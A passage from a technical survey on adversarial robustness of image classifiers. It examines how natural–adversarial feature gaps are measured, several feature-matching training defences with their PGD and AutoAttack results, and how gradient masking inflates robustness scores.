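*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares how two sets of features arrange the same images relative to one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used it to compare layers and networks. Let each row of X hold the natural features of one image and the same row of Y its adversarial features, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

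CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two arrangements have the same shape. *Improving Hyperspectral Adversarial Robustness Under Multiple Attacks* (2022), for example, computes CKA between a network's logits for natural and attacked data.

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either set of features does not change CKA. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose features have no common order or scale. It is a drawback for measuring a feature gap, because the natural and adversarial features go through the same final weights, which do not rotate or shift with them. CKA is 1 in all three rows of the table above, including the one where the images trade places. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that high CKA between layers shows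 similar geometry, not that one layer copies another. A high CKA between natural and adversarial features does not show that the gap is small, although a low one does show that the attack has changed them.

The choice of similarity measure can also affect conclusions about robust networks. An earlier study used CKA to argue that these networks develop similar features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) repeated the comparison with three other measures to check whether the similarity was an artefact of CKA.

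### Why a t-SNE plot is only an illustration

Papers on feature gaps often include a t-SNE plot, which shows each image's features as a dot. t-SNE estimates how likely each pair of points is to be neighbours in the original feature space, then arranges the dots to match those probabilities as closely as possible. In the plot by Gao and colleagues, natural features form clear clusters by class, while adversarial features from different classes are mixed together.

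A t-SNE plot does not preserve the distances between points. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for any clustered dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak separation that produces exactly the same plots, because adding a constant to every squared distance between points does not change t-SNE's result. They also proved that two datasets with almost identical distances can produce completely different plots.

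t-SNE plots can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant points often ended up inside the main clusters. An adversarial example whose features have moved unusually far could therefore appear among natural examples. A t-SNE plot can suggest which images are neighbours, but a defence may have a large feature gap even when its natural and adversarial points overlap.

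### The choice of layer

The same attack produces different gaps at different layers. On an ordinary ResNet-18, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD was larger in the last convolutional stage than in earlier ones, and largest in the last hidden layer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cosine similarity to each class's average features, with adversarial examples diverging mainly in the later layers. An evaluator who measured an early layer could therefore report a small gap for a network with no robustness.

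Later layers can also amplify a small gap. If an early layer's features move by 0.1 and the layers after it can stretch distances by up to 50 times, the last layer's features may move by as much as 5.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, tested the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks. For each layer, they averaged the L∞ gap over adversarial test images, used the average to set a perturbation budget, and ran PGD on the layer's features instead of on the pixels. The networks were less accurate under this attack than under the ordinary pixel attack. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers tested.

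When PGD chose hidden values directly, it found harmful features about as close to the natural ones as the features that pixel attacks produce. The networks' robustness therefore depended on which nearby features an attacker could reach, as well as on the size of the gap. This does not show that their true robust accuracy was lower than reported, because PGD could choose hidden values that no allowed image produces.

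A gap can also exist in only some of a layer's features. Wang and colleagues split their features into robust, non-robust and "domain-specific" parts. They trained the robust part to be similar for natural and adversarial images, but a discriminator could use the domain-specific part to tell the two kinds of image apart almost perfectly. Measuring only the robust part would miss that difference.

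### Separate normalisation statistics

Some researchers have inferred a large distribution gap from batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks. For each channel of features, this layer computes

(value − mean) / standard deviation × scale + offset

The mean and standard deviation are statistics of the images. They come from the current batch during training and from a running average during testing. The network learns the scale and offset.

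Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 16/255. They tested the networks with 2,000 steps of PGD towards a random wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images kept 20.9% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for one trained only on adversarial images. They then gave the mixed network separate normalisation layers for natural and adversarial images, with all other weights shared. This network kept 38.3% accuracy under attack when using the adversarial layers, and was about as accurate on natural images as an ordinary network when using the natural ones.

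The means and variances in the two sets were clearly different. Xie and Yuille concluded that natural and adversarial images come from different domains, and that a single set of statistics cannot describe both. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) used the same design to raise accuracy on natural images. However, *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nobody knows at test time whether an image is natural or adversarial. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids this problem by using the second set only during training.

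Two sets of normalisation layers have separate learned scales and offsets as well as separate batch statistics, and later experiments tested these two effects separately. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) found that a network with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets was as robust as one with everything separate. It also tested group normalisation, which uses no batch statistics. Xie and Yuille had found that this worked as well as two sets of layers, but in the later tests, a network using it with shared scales and offsets had almost no robustness by the end of training. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the different result to their stronger attack.

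Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, repeated the separation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Statistics | Scale and offset | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Shared | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Shared | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Shared | Separate | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
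| Separate | Separate | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate statistics help at the smaller budget, but separate scales and offsets are enough at both budgets. If PGD had been the only attack, the four networks would have looked equally robust.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the original comparison of statistics. Xie and Yuille had computed the statistics for natural images with one set of scales and offsets and those for adversarial images with the other, so part of the difference came from the network itself. When Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through the same set, the difference was almost zero at every layer.

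They then compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on an ordinary network, at a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 86.6% with noise and 0% under attack, but the optimal-transport distance from the natural statistics was about the same in both cases. Channel means and variances are therefore a poor measure of the feature gap, because an attack can make every prediction wrong while barely changing them.

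### What to report with a gap

A reported feature gap should come with:

- the attack, including its loss, number of steps and restarts, and whether the average includes images on which it failed
- the perturbation budget
- the layer, any selection of features within it, and the normalisation parameters used for each kind of image
- the scaling of the features, preferably with the typical distance between natural images of different classes, and the kernel width if the measure is MMD
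- whether the comparison separated the classes, and whether it did so by true label

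## Training hidden features to match

The simplest way to train for a small feature gap is to measure the gap on each batch and add it to the loss. Feature desensitization replaces the measured distance with a discriminator trained alongside the network. Feature disentanglement is meant to isolate the part of the features that an attack has confused and push the rest away from it. Feature scattering instead increases the gap to make harder training images. All three methods scored well under PGD but 5 to 34 percentage points lower under AutoAttack.

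### Feature desensitization

Bashivan and colleagues train three parts together: the feature extractor F, the classifier C that forms the last layer, and a discriminator D. For each batch, PGD turns every natural image x into an adversarial version x′. D receives the features of an image together with its true class y and returns a score, which should be high for natural images and low for adversarial ones. Two of the losses use the softplus function, S(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), which is close to 0 when t is very negative and close to t when t is large:

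L_C = cross-entropy of C(F(x)), given the correct class y

L_D = S(−D(F(x), y)) + S(D(F(x′), y))

L_F = S(−D(F(x′), y))

Training makes three updates on each batch. The first changes F and C to lower L_C, so that the network classifies natural images correctly. The second changes only D, lowering L_D by raising the scores of natural features and reducing those of adversarial ones. The third changes only F, lowering L_F by moving adversarial features so that D scores them as natural features of the same class.

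Suppose D gives natural features a score of 2 and adversarial features a score of −2. L_D is then 0.127 + 0.127, or about 0.25, while L_F is 2.13. If F changes so that the adversarial features also score 2, L_F drops to 0.13 and L_D rises to 2.25, and D has to use some other difference to separate the two sets. Once no difference is left, D can do no better than give all features a score of 0, and L_D settles at 1.39.

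The classification loss covers natural images only, so C never trains on an adversarial example. The labels of adversarial images enter the training only through the discriminator D, and withholding them from D lowered robustness on MNIST. A network trained with a three-layer discriminator kept 97.03% accuracy under PGD when the discriminator received the label, and 90.73% when it did not. A one-layer discriminator with the label gave only 85.96%, so the discriminator also has to be strong enough to find the differences that F should remove.

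Bashivan and colleagues also trained a version that drops the softplus and uses D's raw scores, as in a Wasserstein GAN. The game then approximates an optimal-transport distance between the two sets of features. This version did better on most tests.

Bashivan and colleagues expected feature desensitization to hold up better than adversarial training against new attacks. They argue that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the true adversarial error, while feature desensitization minimises an upper bound from domain adaptation. However, the discriminator D also learns from the examples that PGD returns, so the upper bound covers only those examples. The researchers list the lack of any guarantee against untested attacks as a limitation.

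### A lead that reverses

Their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 include such an attack. TRADES, one of the baselines, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for natural and adversarial images.

| Training | Natural images | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference, PGD to AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% | 3.93 |
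| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.3% | 43.48% | 9.82 |
| Feature desensitization, softplus losses | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% | 9.89 |
| Feature desensitization, Wasserstein losses | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% | 22.05 |

The Wasserstein version leads TRADES by 6 points under PGD but trails it by 6 under AutoAttack, where it beats plain adversarial training by little more than 1 point. The softplus version falls below adversarial training. On MNIST, a 2-point lead over adversarial training shrinks to 0.13 points, and on CIFAR-100 a lead of nearly 4 points becomes a small deficit.

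The Wasserstein version's lead under PGD also mostly disappears under AutoAttack over a range of budgets. Bashivan and colleagues averaged accuracy on CIFAR-10 over budgets from 0 to 32/255, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under PGD, the Wasserstein version scored 0.56, compared with 0.32 for TRADES and 0.28 for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.25 for TRADES and 0.22 for adversarial training.

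A drop of 22 points suggests gradient masking but does not prove it. Some drop is normal, because AutoAttack combines several stronger searches. For a fast form of adversarial training without feature matching, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a drop of about 9 points. The other 13 points could be due to misleading gradients or to running PGD for only 20 steps, which would be an ordinary weakness of the test. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four parts would help distinguish these explanations, but Bashivan and colleagues give only the combined score.

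When a network masks its gradients, adversarial images made on another network often lower its accuracy more than a direct attack does. A network trained with feature desensitization kept 66.49% accuracy on images made on a TRADES network, which is higher than its accuracy under direct PGD. This is evidence against severe masking, though a transfer attack can also fail for other reasons.

### Does the measured gap explain the score?

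Bashivan and colleagues plot estimated divergence against the extra error under attack twice, once for PGD alone at several budgets and once with more attack types added. They do not say in the accompanying text whether the added types include AutoAttack.

Measuring the divergence on AutoAttack's examples would be the most informative test. For the Wasserstein version, the difference between natural and adversarial error is about 27 points under PGD and about 49 under AutoAttack. If the divergence explains the error, it should be much larger on AutoAttack's examples than on PGD's. If it stayed the same, the features would look matched even on examples that the network misclassifies.

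The paired gap has the same limitation. Bashivan and colleagues divided the distance between natural and adversarial features by the length of the natural feature vector and took the median over the test set. The result was clearly smaller for feature desensitization than for the baselines on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets where the method had its largest leads. However, they measured the gap under PGD, so failed attacks could have narrowed it.

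The training did change the features, even when measured without an attack. On natural CIFAR-10 images, about a dozen directions captured 99% of the variation in the network's 512 features (9 in the paper's text, 12 in its appendix), compared with 75 for adversarial training. A dozen is close to the nine directions that a ten-class prediction needs, so the network may have discarded most of what the classifier does not use. Such features have less room for harmless movement on natural images, but AutoAttack's result shows that harmful movement was still possible.

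### A plain distance penalty

Because a discriminator is an elaborate way to make features match, Bashivan and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with a simple penalty on the average distance between F(x) and F(x′). The network reached only about 80% accuracy under attack and did poorly against stronger and unfamiliar attacks. They concluded that forcing similarity directly may not give the same kind of robustness, but they tested this only on MNIST, which is an easy dataset.

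*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* offers a possible reason. The distance between natural and adversarial features can shrink when either set moves towards the other, but moving the natural features towards the adversarial ones corrupts features that were working well. In the paper's experiments, the gradient of the distance penalty often conflicted with the gradient of the classification loss. Holding the natural features constant while computing the penalty removed the conflict, because only the adversarial features could then move.

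The softplus version of feature desensitization already works in one direction, since L_F contains only the adversarial features. Its advantage over the plain penalty may therefore come partly from this and partly from comparing distributions instead of pairs. The MNIST experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Adding the discriminator to adversarial training

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, kept the usual adversarial training loss and added a discriminator to it. Their method, FAAT (feature adaptive adversarial training), gives the discriminator two outputs per class, such as "natural cat" and "adversarial cat", and trains it to choose the correct one. The network then trains on adversarial examples with the loss

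cross-entropy(x′, y) − λ · log P(natural, class y | F(x′))

where P is the probability from the discriminator and λ is a small weight. The added term is lowest when the discriminator is certain that an adversarial cat is a natural cat. Making it look like a natural dog does not lower the loss, so the term discourages the exchange of classes that can defeat overall matching.

Yin and colleagues compared this with a discriminator that had only two outputs, natural and adversarial, on WideResNet-34-10, a larger network than ResNet-18:

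| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 85.23% | 48.93% | 32.36% |
| With a two-output discriminator | 89.75% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| With class labels in the discriminator | 86.51% | 55.18% | 52.13% |

Using class labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points but lowered it on natural images by 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, where each class can be confused with many more others, labels raised accuracy by 4.4 points under AutoAttack and 1.8 points on natural images. These comparisons fit the theory that matching should happen class by class. FAAT's accuracy is only 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so it shows no sign of the problem that affected feature desensitization.

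The 20-point gain over plain adversarial training is less believable because the baseline looks wrong. Its accuracy is more than 16 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap is usually about 4 points for the same kind of network.

Yin and colleagues measured how tightly each class clusters compared with its distance from other classes, separately for natural and adversarial images, and found tighter clusters in both sets. They did not directly measure the distance between an image's natural and adversarial features. Tighter clusters leave more room between classes, which could make the network more robust even if that distance stayed the same.

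### Feature disentanglement

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a network that has already learned from natural images for a few more epochs on adversarial ones. This takes about a third as long as full adversarial training. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, tracked the L∞ gap in the last hidden layer during three kinds of fine-tuning and found that it tended to grow. They saw the same growth in ordinary adversarial training.

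They attribute the growth to "confused" features, the part of the adversarial features that the perturbation has changed. Their method adds two linear blocks, D₁ and D₂, between the extractor and the classifier. Each block multiplies the adversarial features by a matrix. The output of D₁, called f₁, should keep the intrinsic features of the image, and the output of D₂, called f₂, should collect the confused ones. (These blocks have nothing to do with the discriminator D above.)

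Training on each batch has three parts:

- Train D₂ alone, so that the classifier, given f₂, predicts the wrong class to which it currently gives the highest score.
- Train the rest of the network to increase the cosine distance between f₁ and f₂, with f₂ held constant.
- Train the rest of the network to classify f₁ correctly, and to reduce the cosine distance between f₁ and the features that the original network, before fine-tuning, computes for the natural image.

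After training, D₂ is no longer needed. D₁ and the last layer are both linear, so their matrices can be multiplied into a single last layer, which gives the finished network the same form as before. Any effect of the method must therefore come from how it changes the weights during training. The method adds no filter that cleans features at test time, and Zhou and colleagues saw no need to design an adaptive attack against it.

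The separation into intrinsic and confused features is only partial, because the supposedly confused features still contain much of the information needed to recognise a natural image. The classifier correctly labelled 84.88% of natural CIFAR-10 images using f₁ and 39.05% using f₂. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 65.69% and 58.17%.

The ablation separates the contributions of the disentangler and of the alignment with the original network. All four networks are ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10:

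| Training | Natural images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.93% | 51.40% | 45.48% |
| With the disentangler only | 84.63% | 52.68% | 46.88% |
| With alignment only | 84.61% | 51.71% | 46.81% |
| With both | 84.88% | 52.70% | 47.40% |

Each component adds about 1.4 points under AutoAttack, and the two together add 1.9. These gains are small, but they remain under the stronger attack, whereas most of feature desensitization's lead disappears. TRADES still does better on this network, with 48.52%, although it is less accurate on natural images. On WideResNet-34-10, feature disentanglement does better than TRADES, with 51.62% against 49.22%.

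Zhou and colleagues argue that the method improves robustness by narrowing the gap. They report an L∞ gap for their method and for two others, plain fine-tuning and ARREST, which constrains the features during fine-tuning. The gaps do not match the order of the CIFAR-10 scores:

| Method | L∞ feature gap | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature disentanglement | 0.212 | 52.70% | 47.40% |
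| Plain fine-tuning | 0.236 | 51.40% | 45.48% |
| ARREST | 0.453 | 51.23% | 46.23% |

ARREST has almost twice the gap of plain fine-tuning but is slightly more robust under AutoAttack. Under PGD, smaller gaps do go with higher robustness, but plain fine-tuning leads ARREST by only 0.17 points. Three networks are too few to rule out a connection between gap size and robustness, but they do show that gap size is a poor guide to which of two similar methods is more robust.

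The gaps are also not quite comparable. For their own method, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between natural features and f₁, which has already passed through D₁. That block can shrink or enlarge the features, and the cosine distance used in training does not depend on their length. The difference between 0.212 and 0.236 could therefore partly reflect a change in scale.

### Feature scattering

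Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label to make its training images. This can produce *label leaking*, where the perturbation is so closely tied to the label that the network learns to recognise the perturbation instead of the image. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, avoided using the label by perturbing a whole batch at once.

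The method starts by moving each image to a random point in its box. The network's outputs just before the softmax serve as features for both the natural and the perturbed images. An approximate solver uses the cosine distances between the features of every natural image and every perturbed one to compute the optimal-transport distance between the two sets. The matching is soft, so one natural image may be matched partly with several perturbed images. One gradient step then changes all the perturbed images, within the budget, to increase the optimal-transport distance. Finally, the network trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

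The method thus increases the gap when it generates the images and relies on the classification loss to correct for this, since it has no term that pulls natural and adversarial features together. Because of the matching, the optimal-transport distance is also zero when two images exchange features exactly, so the search does not favor such exchanges, even though they are among the most harmful changes an attack can make.

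Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for their own adversarially trained network. Their lowest figure, 60.6%, came from 100 steps of a PGD variant that uses the *CW loss*, the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. An ablation seemed to confirm that the matching was responsible:

| Perturbations used in training | PGD, 20 steps | CW loss, 100 steps |
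| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Made with the correct label | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Each image matched with its own perturbed version | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Each image matched equally with all perturbed images | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Optimal-transport matching | 70.5% | 60.6% |

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the network, and its robust accuracy fell from 60.6% to 36.64%, about 7 points below the 44.04% of the original adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. PGD had failed mainly because its cross-entropy loss guided the search poorly. APGD-CE, which also uses that loss, left accuracy at 64.42%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 37.29%.

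This makes the ablation hard to interpret. Optimal-transport matching added 13 points under PGD, but PGD overestimates the final network's robustness by much more than that, and the size of the error for the other networks is unknown. It is therefore unclear whether matching made the network more robust or only made PGD less effective.

Zhang and Wang had checked for a false result with transfer attacks. Adversarial images made using an undefended network left 89.0% accuracy, and those made using a second network trained with feature scattering left 81.6%. They took this as evidence that training had found a real solution. Their other results were a more useful warning, because scores that still depend so much on the attack's settings are unlikely to be close to the true value. On CIFAR-100, changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to CW, lowered accuracy after 100 steps from 46.2% to 30.6%.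 On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%.

### Moving the classes apart

The margin condition has two sides. A trainer can reduce how far an attack moves the features, or increase the distance they have to move before the prediction changes. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, took the second approach. They give each class a centre p in feature space, which the network learns, and add this loss for an image of class y:

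‖F(x) − p_y‖ − average over other classes j of ( ‖F(x) − p_j‖ + ‖p_y − p_j‖ )

The first term pulls the features towards their own centre. The remaining terms push them away from the other centres and push the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths, using small extra branches to reduce the features to a convenient size.

Their theoretical argument is that if an attack can move features by at most λ, a margin of more than 2λ between the classes guarantees robustness. This is correct, but the loss increases the margin without limiting λ. Suppose two classes have centres 4 apart, and an image's features are 1 from their own centre and 3 from the other. The loss is 1 − (3 + 4) = −6. If the network multiplies all features and centres by 10, the loss falls to −60 and the margin grows tenfold, but an attack also moves the features ten times as far, so the network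 is no more robust. Nothing in the loss prevents this, but it is unclear whether it happened in practice.

Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and 46.7% with it, under 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Their ablation again seemed to support the method. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 0.01% with no separation loss, 13.56% with the loss at one late layer, 20.70% at two layers and 27.23% at three.

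Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the published result for the network they tested. AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%. Its separate attacks affected this network and the feature-scattering network quite differently:

| Attack | Feature scattering | Hidden-space separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.98% | 89.16% |
| Published result under attack | 60.6% | 32.32% |
| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 37.29% | 1.13% |
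| Targeted FAB | 38.48% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 33.91% |
| All four combined | 36.64% | 0.28% |

Cross-entropy was still a usable loss for attacking hidden-space separation, and a better search with it was enough to remove three quarters of the published accuracy. The model trained with feature scattering still classified more than a third of the test images correctly under all four attacks, so it had gained some robustness from training on perturbed images, while hidden-space separation had gained almost none.

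Mustafa and colleagues had checked for gradient masking in several ways. Repeated small steps worked better than one large step, direct attacks worked better than transferred ones, and larger budgets caused more errors. They had also attacked the separation loss together with the classification loss, which lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%. None of these results suggested gradient masking. Square Attack alone would not have suggested it either, since it left accuracy slightly above the published figure.

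### What matching adds to adversarial training

Each method is best compared with a network trained on adversarial examples in the usual way, with both tested under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues provide another case by training one group of features to stay the same under attack and leaving the rest free to change. Each row takes its baseline from the method's own paper, except the feature scattering row, which uses Croce and Hein's results.

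| Method | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the method | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature desensitization | Adversarial training | 36.14% | 37.33% | +1.2 |
| FAAT | Adversarial training | 32.36% | 52.13% | +19.8 |
| Feature disentanglement, ResNet-18 | Plain fine-tuning | 45.48% | 47.40% | +1.9 |
| Feature disentanglement, WideResNet-34-10 | Plain fine-tuning | 48.49% | 51.62% | +3.1 |
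| Wang and colleagues' robust features | Adversarial training | 44.04% | 53.64% | +9.6 |
| Feature scattering | Adversarial training | 44.04% | 36.64% | −7.4 |

The two largest gains come from the weakest comparisons. Zhou and colleagues report 45.81% for plain adversarial training on FAAT's architecture, which would reduce FAAT's gain to about 6 points. Wang and colleagues' baseline has the same AutoAttack score as the 2017 Mądry network. They trained their own network with budgets between 8/255 and 12/255 and stopped early, and either choice could raise robustness without feature matching. Their lead over TRADES is 0.9 points. Croce and Hein's table also includes a network by Rice and colleagues that used plain adversarial training with early stopping and scored 53.42%, about the same as the best feature-matching result here. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it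 shows how much better training can improve a baseline.

Zhou and colleagues give the most reliable estimates, because their networks share the same starting point and schedule. They estimate the benefit of matching at 1 to 3 points.

Recent work studies other kinds of alignment. *Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes the loss of natural accuracy in adversarial training to a mismatch between input features and the network's internal representation, especially for images near a class boundary, and tries to align the two. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns a network's gradients with its features layer by layer. On CIFAR-10, this alignment differed significantly between training and test images. The natural-adversarial gap could also differ between them after training to narrow it, so evaluators should measure the gap on test images.

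### Is the smaller gap the cause?

A method can narrow the feature gap and improve robustness without the narrower gap causing the improvement. All the feature-matching methods above also change other parts of training, such as the gradients that reach the extractor or the tightness of each class. For instance, Zhou and colleagues' disentangler adds as much robustness as their alignment term, although its loss contains no natural features. It may narrow the gap indirectly, but they do not report the gap separately for that network.

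Changes during training do not support a simple causal account either. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow during fine-tuning, yet performance was always best at the last epoch, so they reported results from that epoch. Because the L∞ gap depends on the scale of the features, some of the growth may be harmless, but then removing it would probably not help much.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a method can appear to improve robustness only because the attack used to test it has become less effective. They trained one version of their network on examples from PGD with the cross-entropy loss and another on examples from an attack with the DLR loss. The DLR version scored 5.3 points higher under PGD but 5.3 points lower under AutoAttack, so anyone choosing between them by PGD alone would have picked the less robust network.

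A direct test would be to train several networks that differ only in how strongly the loss narrows the gap, then report each network's gap and its accuracy under a strong attack. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they varied the weight of their alignment term. As the weight increased, natural accuracy rose and accuracy under PGD fell, each by less than 0.6 points. They explain that stronger alignment transfers more information from the original network, which was accurate but had never trained against attacks. Some alignment helped in their ablation, but more of it slightly reduced robustness, so the natural features used as the target matter as well as the distance to them.

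## How gradient masking makes a weak model look robust

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term *gradient masking* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect which training image is most similar, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. Changes that would fool the classifier still exist, but an attacker can't use the gradient to find them.

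To show this, they attacked models without using the models' gradients. They sent images to the target, recorded the labels it returned, trained a substitute model on those labels and used it to compute adversarial examples. With 800 queries, they fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of images and one hosted by Google on 88.94%.

They also found signs of masking in a network adversarially trained with a small budget, 0.15 of the pixel range. At an attack budget of 0.3, a direct attack fooled this network 10.12% of the time, while examples made on a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. The substitute's examples obeyed the same limit, so the direct attack had missed many harmful inputs. Against a network trained with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded less than 1.5% of the time at that budget.

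The term "gradient masking" now covers more than missing gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also applies it to gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, whether or not the defender intended it. One of its examples is a staircase function, which is flat except where it jumps. A one-dimensional version can show how a failed attack produces both a high score and a small feature gap.

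### A failed attack in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the network's only feature F(x) is x rounded down to the nearest tenth. The network predicts the positive class if F(x) is zero or more, and the negative class otherwise. Take x = 0.25, which belongs to the positive class, and a perturbation budget of 0.3.

F is 0.2 for every input from 0.2 up to 0.3, so its gradient at 0.25 is zero. PGD moves by the step size times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns 0.25 however many steps it takes. An evaluator would record an accuracy of 100% and a feature gap of 0.

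The budget allows any input from −0.05 to 0.55. At an input of −0.05, the feature is −0.1, so the network predicts the wrong class. True robust accuracy on this example is 0%, and the feature can move by 0.3.

A random start would sometimes make the attack succeed. The allowed range is 0.6 wide and its harmful part is 0.05 wide, so one start in twelve lands in the harmful part, and ten starts have a 58% chance of including at least one that does. Such starts are much rarer for images, which have thousands of dimensions. Random starts also make the gap harder to interpret. A start at 0.52 gives a feature of 0.5, which is as far from 0.2 as the harmful value is, but the prediction stays correct.

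An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the feature were x itself. PGD then moves steadily downwards and reaches −0.05.

### One failure falsifies two measurements

Write A(x) for the input that an attack returns when it starts from x. The two measurements are then

measured robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which the network classifies A(x) correctly

mean paired gap = average of ‖F(A(x)) − F(x)‖

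Measured robust accuracy and the feature gap both depend on the same attack outputs A(x). If the attack returns every input unchanged, measured robust accuracy equals natural accuracy and the gap is zero for any network. Because the natural and adversarial sets are then identical, other measures of the gap (maximum mean discrepancy, optimal-transport distance and the discriminator's divergence) are also zero, and the two sets coincide on a t-SNE plot.

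Partial failures are more common. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 images, and moves their features by 5 each and the features of the other 60 by 0.5 each. The score is 60% and the mean gap is 2.3. A stronger attack then breaks 30 more images, also moving their features by 5 each. The score falls to 30% and the mean gap rises to 3.65, although the network hasn't changed.

A small gap therefore cannot independently confirm a high score. A correlation between the two has the same problem, because the score and the gap tend to change together when a researcher tries attacks of different strengths, even if the defence does nothing to the features.

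However, masking does not always produce a small gap. A zero gradient leaves the input where it started, but a misleading gradient can move the features a long way in a harmless direction. The gap is then large, but it still understates how much harmful movement is possible.

### Missing, wrong and random gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what the network learns during training. They studied nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They then corrected for the faulty gradients and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

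*Shattered* gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. Rounding and numerical instability both cause them. Gradients can also be shattered when every operation has a gradient, if following the gradients does not lead to a high loss, as on a very rugged loss surface.

For example, a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which values are largest. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. When Croce and Hein tested the network, the gradient-based FAB attack left accuracy at its level on unmodified images, 79.28%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and a longer run on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%.

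*Stochastic* gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random on each query. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, while the attacker needs a perturbation that works on average. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 1, but randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient has the correct sign only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the average of 20 gradients and 84% for the average of 100.

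Croce and Hein attacked a randomised defence by Yang and colleagues, averaging 20 gradients per step. Its published accuracy was 52.8%. APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 30.1%, and the full set of attacks to 26.3%. Randomness also makes the feature gap harder to measure, since two passes of the same unaltered image can give different features. An evaluator needs to measure that difference as a baseline.

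*Vanishing* and *exploding* gradients often occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per run. If each run halves the gradient, 30 runs shrink it by a factor of about a billion. Doubling at each run enlarges it by the same factor.

### How large logits silence the cross-entropy loss

Gradients can also vanish in a network of ordinary depth if its logits are large. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

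L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

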